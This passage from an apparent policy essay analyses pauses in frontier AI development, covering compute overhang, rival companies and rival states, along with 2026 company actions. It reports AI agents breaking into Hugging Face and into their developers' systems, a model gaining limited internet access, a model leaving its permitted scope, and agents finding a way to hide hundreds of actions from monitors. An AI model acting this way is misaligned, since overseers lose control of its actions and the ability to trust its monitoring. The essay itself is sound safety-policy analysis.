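| B pauses until C catches up | Month 45, by B or C | 9 months | 13.9% |
| Everyone stops for 12 months | Month 48, by A | 12 months | 13.5% |

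If rivals don't change their pace, the leader's pause delays the first launch by the length of the pause or of its lead, whichever is shorter. Here A pauses for twelve months but leads by only four, so the first launch is delayed by four months and B becomes the leader. The change of leader can matter more than the delay. If B were less careful, with a launch risk of 20% when A's was 15%, the pause would raise the risk of the first launch from 15% to 19.3%.

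Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety. In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize. When one company slows down slightly, the others become more likely to win, and a company with a good chance at a huge prize has more to lose in a catastrophe. With three companies, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each company would keep anyway, and otherwise speed up. With four companies, the prize must be more than eight times that amount for rivals to slow down.

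A rival that has been copying the leader's methods might slow down unintentionally because it would have less to copy. Gan concludes that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and companies would choose the slow pace that suits them all. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help foreign developers.

### Overhang

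Even a pause that binds everyone may delay the launch by less than its own length, because developers can use the computing power and algorithms that build up in the meantime to catch up afterwards. Gan assumes that a company's computing power doubles every six months. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every eight months. If both trends continued through a one-year pause, developers would resume with four times the computing power and nearly three times the efficiency, an effective increase of about eleven times. Both rates are uncertain, since Gan's is an assumption and Ho and colleagues' describes the years before 2024.

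In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. The table applies the model's equations to a complete 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month period.

| Growth of computing power during the pause | Time needed afterwards | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| Half the normal rate | 14.4 months | 8.4 months |
| None | 18 months | 12 months |

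With normal growth, more than half of the pause is lost, and the research that follows moves more than a third faster at every level of capability. If the danger of each advance rises in proportion to speed (the case where ζ is 2), it also rises by more than a third. But safety researchers still get the full 12 months before the risky part begins, which is why an early pause lowers risk in Gan's model of a single company.

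Besides slowing algorithm research, a pause would probably slow the growth of computing power, because investors pay for new data centres partly because they expect developers to train larger models in them. The size of this effect depends on how long people expect the pause to last. A company that knows it will resume in six months has good reason to keep buying chips, which it also needs to serve existing customers. A long international halt would discourage chip purchases more, and MIRI's draft treaty would restrict chips and algorithm research directly. After any pause, governments could require developers to resume in steps, so that they didn't use all the accumulated computing power at once.

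### What companies promised and did

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it weakened that promise, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is consistent with leakage, since a company with no lead barely delays transformative AI by pausing. But if every company near the front adopts the same rule, none of them will pause.

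*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed in July by employees of several AI companies, describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. More than 1,100 people signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out how much the signatories disagreed. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

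OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring. According to a Russian news report, Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power the monitored models used. If that applied to all of a company's research and its total computing power stayed fixed, research in Gan's model would run about 9% slower. After a year, research would be about a month behind, a longer delay than the August pause.

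Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had discovered break-ins by its own models that summer, so it had reasons to stop apart from any wish to follow its rival.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down whenever safeguards fall behind. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that he had seen little sense in such proposals in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers. He now thought that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning resembles the alarm example, in which a slowdown does more good once people have seen what AI can do.

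Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Their commitments were narrower. Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposed limits on the rate of progress depended on companies coordinating with help from governments. The White House accord that followed contains no such limits. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up.

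OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on 20 September, after one of them gained limited internet access. Reuters reported later that month that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests. During the pause, OpenAI used AI agents to attack its own systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying the agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let the agents escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

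The pause therefore produced real security work, but this doesn't show that the repaired systems are secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

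Whether rivals would follow a pause remains largely untested. OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise about evaluators within hours, but keeping that promise barely slows a company down. No rival is publicly known to have stopped training because OpenAI did, or to have sped up to take advantage. These pauses lasted days or weeks, while Bostrom puts the leading company's advantage at a few months, so rivals had little time to overtake and little reason to change their plans. Tan predicted that warning shots would fail to slow the race because winning would still be worth as much. The companies stopped briefly to repair their defences, which counts somewhat against the prediction, but then resumed. A six-month pause by a company with a three-month lead would be a much harder test.

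### Rival states

A rule that binds every American company allows a longer pause than any one company could take alone without falling behind, because the gap between countries is wider than the gap between companies. If the closest foreign rival is about a year behind, as Gan assumes, the United States could pause for most of a year without losing the lead. The result of a longer pause depends on what the rival does.

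Leopold Aschenbrenner, who co-wrote the model of growth and risk with Trammell, doubts that an agreement to slow down could last. In a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he argues that any agreement would be "extremely unstable" because a state only months behind on AGI might never catch up and "'breakout' is too easy", meaning that one side could secretly resume development and win before the other could react.

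The temptation to break a treaty with a secret project depends on how much a lead of a few months is worth. If inspectors discovered the project after two months and the other side then resumed at once, the cheater would have a two-month lead. In Gan's calibration, which describes companies, a lead of that length over one equal rival raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 54%. Few governments would break a treaty for that. If two months decided the outcome, as Aschenbrenner fears, the agreement could survive only if cheating were detected very quickly.

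*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to AGI makes opponents more likely to race as well, and that its benefits may be smaller than its advocates think. If so, a country that speeds up to stay ahead may end up with the same lead and less time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

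Amodei's essay ranks possible agreements with rival states by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be hardest. He argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make development much safer. Each side would have less to fear from a speed limit than from a halt, since its own research would continue. But inspectors can more easily confirm that a data centre is idle than that the research inside it is going slowly.
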